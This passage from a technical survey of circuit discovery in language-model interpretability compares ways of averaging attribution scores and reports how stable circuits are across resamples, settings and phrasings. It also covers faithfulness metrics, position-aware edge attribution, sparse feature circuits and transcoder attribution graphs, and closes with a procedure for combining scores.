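| B: −0.3 on every pair | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 90% |
| C: −5 on one pair in ten, otherwise 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10% |

The mean puts C first, the median puts B first, and the other two rules put A first.

Sometimes the scores cancel only because of how the metric is defined. Suppose half the clean sentences have plural subjects and half have singular ones, and the metric is always the probability of "are" minus that of "is". An edge that carries grammatical number will then score negative on one half and positive on the other. Defining the metric for each pair as the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one fixes this.

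Scores can also cancel because a component really does help on some inputs and hurt on others. For example, when corrupted inputs replace the names in the first clause, an IOI head that always copies the first name in the sentence helps if that name is the answer and hurts if it is not. Averaging over both name orders removes the head from the ranking, but averaging within each order shows both effects.

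Taking absolute values before averaging keeps such edges, but it also raises the scores of noisy ones. If an edge's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is about $0.8\sigma$, and adding more pairs does not reduce it. The median ignores outliers, including the rare pairs on which an edge like C is decisive.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count how often each component scores highly. They take the top 10 per cent of components on each of 1,000 examples and keep those that appear for at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG scores for attention heads and MLPs, the kept set covered 88.6 per cent of a single example's top components, at the median over models and tasks. For individual MLP neurons the figure was 3.9 per cent, so the kept set typically missed nearly all of an example's top neurons.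 Components with high counts also do not always matter to the task. On a Boolean logic task, the same components recurred across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type.

The signed mean remains a reasonable default because it estimates a definite quantity and its sampling error shrinks with more pairs. The mean absolute score is also worth computing. If it is large while the signed mean is near zero, either the edge's scores are noisy or its positive and negative effects cancel across pairs. Splitting the pairs by a property such as name order can distinguish these cases.

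### Drawing a new sample

Méloux and colleagues tested how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They generated 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original pairs with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same generators and, for IOI and Greater-Than, on paraphrased prompts. They considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. The table gives the mean Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits.

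| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |
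| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size share 72 per cent of their edges when their similarity is 0.561, and about half when it is 0.33. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement means little, because the circuit has only one edge under the usual settings.

Circuits found with bootstrap samples differ more from one another than circuits found with new datasets do. This is odd, because two bootstrap samples should in theory differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66 per cent of inputs with bootstrap samples, but on only 15 per cent with new datasets. The original and newly generated datasets therefore probably differ in size or composition, so these averages are not good evidence that resampling matters more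 than rephrasing.

Wu and colleagues tested whether better scores would make circuits more stable. They drew four samples of 1,000 pairs from about 10,000 per task and compared the resulting circuits, which gives six comparisons for each circuit size. They tested EAP-IG and CEAP, their conductance-based method, on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by picking irrelevant edges that happen to recur. Four samples are few, however, and both methods used 200 integration steps, far more than the five Hanna and colleagues settled on, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds at five steps.

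### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues found that changing the settings of an attribution method can produce a very different circuit. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, they compared seven configurations with the median circuit of the set. That circuit came from EAP-IG with scores summed over the data, which ranks edges as the mean does, and with average activations as the replacement values. Switching to the median score and corrupted activations gave a circuit with a similarity of 0.086 to the median circuit.

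This comparison changes two settings at once, and the circuits differ in size: one has 28 edges and the other has 10. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the similarity would be only 0.36. The reported value implies that they share three edges.

Another row of the same comparison shows the effect of each change separately. With summed scores and corrupted activations, the circuit has 16 edges and a similarity of 0.571, so all 16 must belong to the 28-edge circuit. Changing the replacement value therefore only removed edges, and switching from sum to median then replaced most of the remaining ones.

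This instability is weak evidence about circuits that work, because the circuits tested performed poorly. All five configurations with corrupted activations kept 10 to 23 edges and disagreed with the model on 20 per cent of inputs, regardless of which edges they kept. At this size, the edges may barely affect the output, which would make the choice among them nearly arbitrary. On IOI in the same model, circuits of 3 to 12 edges disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of inputs.

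Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small by varying the resampling method and several settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of them. The edge from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits appeared in 92 per cent. A small set of edges seems to recur across circuits while the others vary. Jaccard similarity obscures this pattern because it counts all edges equally.

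The scoring method also affects the resulting circuit. Li and Subramani built circuits of heads and MLPs with EAP-IG and with RelP. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. More input pairs cannot resolve this disagreement, because each method's scores converge on that method's own average.

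### Rephrasing the prompts

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between phrasings than those in the paraphrase figures above. They took 1,000 agreement pairs from a mixture of templates, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each pair, and compared the circuits with one another. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

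The two studies are compatible because they select edges at different stages. Méloux and colleagues average scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges, and averages over similar mixtures of prompts will resemble each other even if the individual prompts do not. Wu and colleagues select edges for each prompt first, so differences between prompts remain visible.

Their agreement templates also differ in structure. One pair begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the subject comes well before the missing verb. Another is "The teachers the parent", where the noun that determines the verb's number is the last word, so the network doesn't need to carry that number to a later position. These sentences probably need different edges, which may partly explain the two groups.

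The circuits for these two pairs had 712 and 754 edges, of which they shared about 164. When Wu and colleagues ran the first pair's circuit on the second pair, it favoured the wrong verb form, with a metric of −0.22 compared with 0.12 for the full model. The second pair's circuit worked better on the first pair, with a metric of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

Changing the template does not always split the circuits into distinct groups. In Greater-Than, where the templates differ in the digits of the year, the circuits changed gradually from one template to the next.

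### One circuit per task, or several

Wu and colleagues argue from these results that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task with endlessly many templates and different templates activate different circuits. An intervention on a circuit may therefore fail, or even backfire, on phrasings outside the original data.

The warning about interventions is sound, but the rest of the argument needs a further premise, because a few circuits could handle endlessly many templates. Wu and colleagues used 15 sentence constructions for agreement, each in a singular and a plural version, and found two groups. If new constructions mostly joined one of these groups, a short list of circuits could cover the task, though we couldn't rule out a third group.

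In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often circuits transfer between variants of a task. They varied the syntax, subject matter or complexity of the prompts, for instance by adding a third person to IOI. They built a circuit from 600 prompts of each variant and tested it on 200 prompts of another. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful than the circuit built from the tested variant, by more than resampling noise. Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

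Complete failure and full interchangeability were therefore both rare. One-way transfer often suggests that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed. The near-zero overlap between Wu and colleagues' groups therefore does not by itself show how badly the circuits would perform on each other's prompts.

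Averaging scores over different kinds of prompt can produce a circuit that works on all of them. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found from addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found from box questions alone had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, slightly better than the box circuit. It was largely a union of the other two, with only 2 per cent of its edges in neither. A circuit's faithfulness on a mixed dataset therefore doesn't show whether it combines parts used for different prompts.

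Reporting locations for each template avoids this mixing, but it splits the data into smaller samples and repeats the same result wherever two templates share a circuit. Templates are also not always the right unit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced IOI circuits for single prompts with a method that identifies which earlier outputs make each attention head attend where it does. The circuits grouped by the order of the names in GPT-2 small, but followed smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The same set of templates may therefore need two groups in one model and more in another.

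Researchers can also use the scores to group the inputs. Before averaging any scores, Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by which edges had high scores on them. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, the clusters also gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs for random splits of the data. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues also supplied the number of clusters for these tests, which a researcher with a new task would not know.

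Wu and colleagues tested sparse models, which are trained with most of their weights at zero, hoping that they would reuse one circuit for all templates. On a task of closing quotation marks in code, the average similarity between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of comparable accuracy. Sparse models with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between unrelated tasks.

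A practical compromise is to start with separate templates and merge those whose circuits work on each other's inputs. This supports a claim about the tested templates, but whether it holds for new phrasings remains an open question for each model.

### Faithful on average, unfaithful on single inputs

A circuit can match the model over a dataset but be far off on individual prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the hand-found IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported to recover 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. On single prompts the figure varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues worried that the circuit matched the model partly because very high values offset very low ones.

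Mean scores suit some prompts better than others, but averaging does not fully explain the fluctuations in faithfulness. They remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each agreement pair. On one pair, unfaithfulness (the distance of faithfulness from 1) was 0.27 with 31 edges, about 20 with about 826 edges, and about 80 at some larger sizes.

They trace the extreme values to the denominator. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in the metric between the corrupted and clean inputs, divided by the full model's change. Two invented input pairs illustrate the effect.

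| | Model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.400 | 0.360 | −0.040 | 0.9 |
| Pair 2 | 0.002 | 0.042 | +0.040 | 21 |

The circuit's error is the same on both pairs, but the model hardly responds to the second, so the ratio becomes very large. In Wu and colleagues' data, extreme unfaithfulness coincided with a near-zero change in the full model, and the gap itself tended to be smaller on those pairs.

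Wu and colleagues also explain why circuits of a fixed size capture a smaller share of the effect on weak pairs. When the model responds less, the scores of the most important edges shrink a great deal while those of the many minor edges hardly change, so the top few hundred edges account for less of the total. They call this selective contribution scaling.

The result therefore depends on how one averages faithfulness. For the two invented pairs, the mean of the ratios is 10.95, while dividing the circuit's summed changes by the model's gives 0.402/0.402, or 1. Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of sums because edge scores are also averages over pairs and because it gives little weight to pairs on which the model barely responds. But the value of 1 is misleading here, since the circuit is wrong on both pairs and the errors cancel. Dividing the summed absolute gaps by the model's summed changes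 gives 0.2, which reflects the errors without becoming very large.

Wu and colleagues conclude that variation across single inputs is largely benign. This is convincing for the extreme outliers, but less so for the wide spread in the middle half of the IOI prompts, where tiny denominators are unlikely to be the main cause. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit consistently recovered more of the logit difference for one order of the names than for the other, which fits the grouping that Franco and colleagues later found in the same model.

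### A procedure for combining scores

1. **Label the pairs.** Record each pair's template and any property that might reverse an edge's effect, such as name order. Define the metric as the right answer minus the wrong one for every pair, so that avoidable cancellations do not enter the scores.

2. **Score 600 to 1,000 pairs per template and set aside another 200.** Rai and colleagues used 600 and 200 for each variant, and Li and Subramani used 1,000 and 200 for each task. For an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean, a 95 per cent interval extends about 20 per cent either side of the mean with 100 pairs and 6 per cent with 1,000.

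3. **Store the score of every edge on every pair and resample the pairs.** This needs no further runs of the model. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, the scores take up about 130 megabytes. Average and select again for each resample, and report an interval for each edge's mean, the share of resamples that include the edge, and the mean Jaccard similarity of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and a similarity above 0.8. In their own bootstrap tests only the one-edge circuit reached that level, so a lower value is better treated as a reason to report the stable edges separately than as a reason to discard the result.

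4. **Repeat the selection with other reasonable settings.** At a minimum, compare the mean with the median and EAP-IG with one other scoring method, at the same circuit size. The Greater-Than result shows how much the first choice can matter, and the low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP shows the same for the second.

5. **Patch some edges exactly on a random subset of pairs.** A bootstrap interval surrounds the average of the linear estimates, so it can be narrow and still miss the true effect. The exact measurements are more useful for correcting the average scores, as in Guided-AP, than for replacing them. When Zhang and colleagues used the few measurements directly as the averages, the errors were 6 to 15 times as large.

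6. **Hold out whole templates.** Find the circuit without one template, test it on that template's reserved pairs, and compare it with the circuit found on that template alone. Count a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds the variation under resampling, as Rai and colleagues do. Where transfer fails, report the template separately.

7. **Report the gaps as well as the faithfulness.** Give the ratio of sums for each template, together with the distribution of unnormalised gaps on single pairs. A few huge ratios with ordinary gaps point to small denominators, whereas large gaps concentrated in one template or name order mean that the circuit is missing something those prompts need.

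## Choosing the unit: components, token positions or sparse features

The scores described so far apply to whole components or to the edges between them, and most methods sum them over the tokens of the prompt. In the agreement example, such a score can show that a head affects the choice between "are" and "is", but not whether it does so at "keys" or at "cabinet", or which part of its output carries whether the subject is singular or plural. The same head may also carry the meaning of the noun. A matched pair keeps that meaning out of the score, but the score still applies to the whole head.

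Researchers can divide components by token position, by direction in activation space, or both. Finer units give more specific results, but there are far more of them to score, and the directions usually come from a separately trained network.

### Adding up scores over positions

The table gives invented scores for three edges on the prompt "The keys on the cabinet". It leaves out the opening "The", where every score is zero.

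| Edge | "keys" | "on" | "the" | "cabinet" | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The sum ranks B first and A last. A's two large effects cancel, while B's small effects at many tokens add up to more than C's total. The sum is still a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching an edge at all positions together. But a circuit that keeps edge A at "keys" and cuts it at "cabinet" could do better, and the sum doesn't show this.

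Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both distortions on IOI in GPT-2 small. When they summed signed scores over positions instead of absolute ones, 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges changed, compared with 3.9 per cent when they applied the same rule to different subsets of the data. Taking the largest absolute value instead of the sum changed 17.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent between subsets. Most of the top edges therefore stay the same under either choice, but changing the rule replaces four to five times as many edges as changing the data subset.

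### Edges that cross positions

Each token position has its own residual stream, so an ordinary EAP edge connects two components at the same position and does not show the information that attention moves between positions. Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives every component a separate node at each position and adds edges for these transfers.

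The output of a head at position $t$ is

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the head's queries, keys and values, $d$ is their dimension, and $W_O$ maps the result into the residual stream. Three edges run from position $j$ to the head at position $t$:

- The value edge replaces $v_j$ with its corrupted value and leaves the attention weights alone.
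- The key edge replaces $k_j$ and recomputes the weights.
- The query edge replaces $q_t$ only in its product with $k_j$, then recomputes the weights.

In each case PEAP calculates the altered output $z^*_t$ exactly and scores the edge as

$$(z^*_t - z_t) \cdot \nabla_{z_t} M$$

As in AtP\*, the linear estimate therefore begins only after the softmax.

For a value edge, the change in output is $\alpha_{tj} W_O (v^*_j - v_j)$. If a head at "cabinet" places a weight of 0.8 on "keys", and the change in the value would lower the metric by 0.3 at a weight of 1, the edge scores −0.24. A score that is large in magnitude on this edge suggests that the head copies the grammatical number directly from the noun. If the large score were on the value edge from "on", an earlier layer would probably have copied the number there. Large scores on the key and query edges would mean that the difference in number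 changes where the head attends.

### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Averaging scores by position requires each position to play the same role in every prompt. This holds for Greater-Than, where all prompts follow one template and have the same number of tokens. Replacing "the war" with "the Black Plague" in some prompts would break the alignment, because every later word would shift by one position.

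Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that covers the whole prompt. For IOI prompts in which the answer comes first, their hand-written schema is:

| Span | Example |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| Indirect object | Mary |
| Conjunction | and |
| Subject, first mention | John |
| Next word | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| Subject, second mention | John |
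| Second action | gave a drink |
| Final word | to |

The schema defines a smaller, abstract graph in which each span counts as one position. For an abstract edge $e$, let $f_x(e)$ be the set of real edges that it stands for in prompt $x$. Its score over a dataset $D$ is

$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $g_x(e')$ is the score of a real edge. The search selects a circuit in the abstract graph. To test it on a prompt, one maps each selected edge back to all the real edges it stands for.

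Scores can still cancel within a span, so words with different roles need separate spans. The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore use separate schemas for the two name orders in IOI. A shared schema would have to put both names in one span, mixing the scores of the right and wrong answers.

Writing a schema by hand requires some knowledge of the task and the model. To automate this step, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, three groups of five prompts. It proposed one schema per group and then merged the three. If it could apply the merged schema to fewer than 80 per cent of the 15 prompts, the process started again. Once a schema passed this test, the model used it to divide every prompt in the dataset into spans.

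In a second version, Claude also received information about which tokens affect the studied model most. This version multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of the metric, turned the results into shares with a softmax, and marked every token whose share was above average. Claude was told to give a token its own span if the marks recurred across many prompts.

On Greater-Than, GPT-2 splits "1741" into "17" and "41", and only the second token determines which endings are valid. With the marks, Claude separated the two tokens, as the hand-written schema does. Without them, it put the whole year into one span, and small circuits were less faithful.

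The procedure needs checking. In one IOI setting, Claude validly divided 48 per cent of prompts in one run and 92 per cent in another, and the main results use the best of three runs. When a person applied the same schemas, they agreed with Claude on 82 to 100 per cent of spans. Newer models would probably make fewer errors.

### Circuit size and faithfulness with positions

Haklay and colleagues compared position-aware circuits with ordinary ones on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to test it. They report the circuit's metric divided by the full model's, and how often the circuit and the full model give the same top token. On all the tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with the full model at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Circuits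 from the automatic schemas with marked tokens did about as well as those from hand-written schemas.

Part of this saving comes from the counting method. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at all twelve positions of a Greater-Than prompt even if the edge matters at only one, so it looks larger in this comparison than in a count of distinct edges between components. The position-aware circuit still better shows where in the prompt the model performs the computation.

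One task used prompts such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many", followed by a question about whom "she" refers to. The team kept only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave the wrong, stereotyped answer, "nurse". Some small circuits often answered "doctor" instead, and the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. This reversal was stronger in position-aware circuits.

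### Sparse autoencoders

Positions do not separate the different kinds of information within one activation vector. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

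$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a sparse feature, and the coefficient $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its activation. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary misses. Training penalises large errors and the use of many sparse features at once. Researchers interpret a sparse feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes. For example, one feature might be active on plural nouns and another on words that begin a relative clause.

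### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply attribution patching to these coefficients. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Replace each attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector with its decomposition. The terms add up to the original vector, so the model's output stays the same, but every coefficient and every error is now a separate node at each token position.
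2. Run the model on the clean and corrupted inputs and store the values of all nodes.
3. Run a backward pass and store the gradient of the metric at each node.
4. Score the nodes, average over the input pairs, and keep those whose absolute score exceeds a threshold $T_N$.
5. Score the edges between the remaining nodes and keep those above a second threshold, $T_E$.

With plain attribution, the node scores are

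$$s(f_i) = (f'_i - f_i)\; v_i \cdot \nabla_x M, \qquad s(\epsilon) = (\epsilon' - \epsilon) \cdot \nabla_x M$$

where a prime marks the value on the corrupted input. The constant $b$ cancels in the subtraction, so these scores add up to $(x' - x) \cdot \nabla_x M$, the score of the whole activation. The method therefore splits a component's score into parts. An MLP with a score of −1.9, for instance, might have −1.2 from a sparse feature for plural nouns, −0.6 from one for singular nouns and −0.1 from the error. In practice Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points, because the plain estimate understates the effects of the first MLP and the early residual stream.

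Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as a constant when they compute the gradients of the sparse features. The error is the activation minus its reconstruction. If gradients also passed through the error, any change in a coefficient would change the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts. These changes would cancel, so every coefficient would have a gradient of zero.

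The score of an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ is

$$s(u \to d) = \nabla_d M \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u' - u)$$

If $u$ falls by 2, $d$ changes by 0.5 for each unit of $u$, and the metric changes by 0.3 for each unit of $d$, the edge's score is −0.3. The score of an edge between two successive points of the residual stream would also include effects that pass through the attention and MLP nodes in between. The method subtracts these effects to avoid counting them twice.

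On four kinds of agreement sentence, about 100 nodes accounted for more than half of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as the nodes, the same procedure needed about 1,500 and 50,000 respectively. The comparison is biased towards sparse features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits, while removing those of attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The tests also left the first third of the network intact, because sparse features there respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. Mueller and colleagues later found sparse features no better than neurons for isolating a chosen variable.

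The smaller circuits are short enough to read. Marks and colleagues examined 86 nodes of Pythia-70M on sentence openings such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which the model should continue with "have". The nodes form two routes. In the first, sparse features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the second, sparse features that respond to the boundaries of the relative clause help move this information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has sparse features that stay active through a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. Scores for whole heads would not distinguish these roles. However, the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they describe only part of the mechanism.

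### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their sparse features were useful for changing a model. They trained classifiers on the activations of the two models to tell professors' biographies from nurses' biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by using gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession.

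The scores in this test were computed without matched pairs and estimated how setting each sparse feature to zero would affect the classifier's loss on the training biographies. The resulting circuits had 67 sparse features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers inspected each feature and judged 55 of those in Pythia and 43 of those in Gemma irrelevant to profession, most obviously those that promote language associated with women. They set the irrelevant features to zero and then retrained the final classification layer on the same biased data.

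The table gives accuracies in per cent. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match gender, so the ideal is 50. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
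| Random sparse features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant sparse features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers were nearly as good as ones trained on balanced data. Removing random sparse features changed almost nothing, so the result depended on which features were removed. The neurons in the fifth row did worse, even though the researchers had used the balanced labels to choose them. Neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession.

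This is good evidence that the removed set carried information about gender and that people could recognise it, but weaker evidence about any single sparse feature, because the researchers removed dozens together. Gender is also an easy shortcut to recognise in a biography, and the test covers only one pair of professions. A method that classifies biographies by their similarity to a set of concepts, without sparse autoencoders, reached 83.3 per cent profession accuracy with Pythia and 90.2 per cent with Gemma.

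### Attribution graphs for single prompts

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but leaves the computation that produced it unchanged. The effect of one sparse feature on another still passes through non-linear MLPs, so a gradient only approximates it. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features, so it can replace the MLP.

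In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, whose sparse features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To build a replacement model for a given prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the MLPs, add the remaining error at each layer and position as a constant, and fix the attention weights and layer normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The replacement gives exactly the original model's output on the prompt, and its only non-linear step is the threshold that determines whether each sparse feature becomes active.

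Before that threshold, the input to a sparse feature $t$ is a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight. The result is an attribution graph, with the prompt's tokens, the active sparse features, the errors and the output logits as nodes.

Suppose a sparse feature that promotes "are" receives 3.0 from a feature for a plural subject, 1.0 from a feature that signals that a verb is due, and −0.5 from an error node, for a total input of 3.5. Comparing a clean input with a corrupted one would give the edge from the verb-due feature a score of zero, because a verb is due in both sentences. The attribution graph gives that edge a weight of 1.0, because it compares each source with an activation of zero. An attribution graph therefore shows whatever supports the answer on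 one prompt, including the general conditions that cancel out in a matched pair. It does not separate grammatical number from these other causes, and it gives no average over a task.

Because the attention weights are held constant, the graph also shows only what a head carries from one word to another, not why the head attends to the first word. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group" after an opening bracket and an N, "National" had little influence on the remaining letters in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention, an effect the graph omits.

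The sums are exact for the replacement model, so the researchers also tested that model against the original. The estimated influence of one sparse feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Without the error terms and the fixed attention, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the original model's top token on half of the test prompts.

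### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

One way to isolate a piece of information in an attribution graph is to change the model and keep the prompt the same. Friedman and Song (2026) did this in *Circuit-Diff* with MEMIT, a method that edits a stored fact through small changes to the MLP weights. In their main example, they edit Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They build an attribution graph of the same prompt before and after the edit, using one transcoder for both, and look for sparse features that appear or disappear.

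Their ranking uses each node's influence, the combined strength of all paths from the node to the answer's logit. To compute it, one takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these edges, the strengths of all paths are

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For a node $n$ with activation $a_n$ before the edit and $a^*_n$ after it, the score is

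$$\phi_n = |\delta_n|\,|\Delta I_n|, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{a^*_n - a_n}{\max(a^*_n, a_n)}$$

where $\Delta I_n$ is the change in influence, measured on "Paris" before the edit and on "Rome" after it. The value of $\delta_n$ is 1 for a node that appears and −1 for one that disappears.

By this standard almost everything changes, and across 500 edits, nodes that had appeared made up 94.4 per cent of the edited graphs. Friedman and Song therefore measured how far activations move on prompts about other subjects, and kept only nodes whose activations moved further than 99 per cent of those movements. This left 14.0 per cent of the nodes that had appeared and 3.2 per cent of those that had disappeared.

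In the Eiffel Tower example, the nodes that disappeared include sparse features active on "Grand Palais at Paris" and on the French Revolution, while the nodes that appeared include features for Roman antiquity and the papacy. Some highly ranked sparse features recurred across many unrelated edits and had no clear meaning. They probably reflect the editing method rather than the edited fact.

Patching gives mixed support to the ranking. Across 24 edits, Friedman and Song activated the top 5 per cent of gained nodes in the unedited model, which raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of nodes chosen by influence alone. The two choices suppressed the old answer about equally (42.4 and 41.3), but after the filter, influence alone suppressed it more (35.3 compared with 24.8). These figures use the most effective patching strength for each set, so they are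 upper bounds. The transcoder also described the model less well after the edit. The share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens, instead of ending in error nodes, typically fell by about 0.3 on edited facts.

To reduce dependence on one wording, the software can pool scores over several phrasings of a fact. It adds up each sparse feature's scores over token positions, because positions do not match between phrasings, and divides by the prompt's median. It discards sparse features that rise in some phrasings and fall in others. For the rest, with pooled score $\Phi_i(p)$ on phrasing $p$, it calculates

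$$\left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{p=1}^{m} \Phi_i(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Setting $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ favours sparse features that recur across phrasings, and $\rho = 2$ favours ones that are strong on a single phrasing. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and of 4, 0, 0, 0 both have an ordinary mean of 1. The first set gives 1 under both settings, but the second gives 0.25 with $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and 2 with $\rho = 2$. Friedman and Song did not evaluate this step. It also sums over positions, which loses the detail that schemas keep.

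### The costs of finer units

| Unit | Model | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between components | GPT-2 small | 32,491 |
| The same with positions, on IOI | GPT-2 small | About 593,000 |
| The same with positions, on IOI | Llama-3-8B | About 25.7 million |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Pythia-70M | About 620,000 at each token |
| Transcoder features | Gemma-2-2B | About 426,000 at each token |

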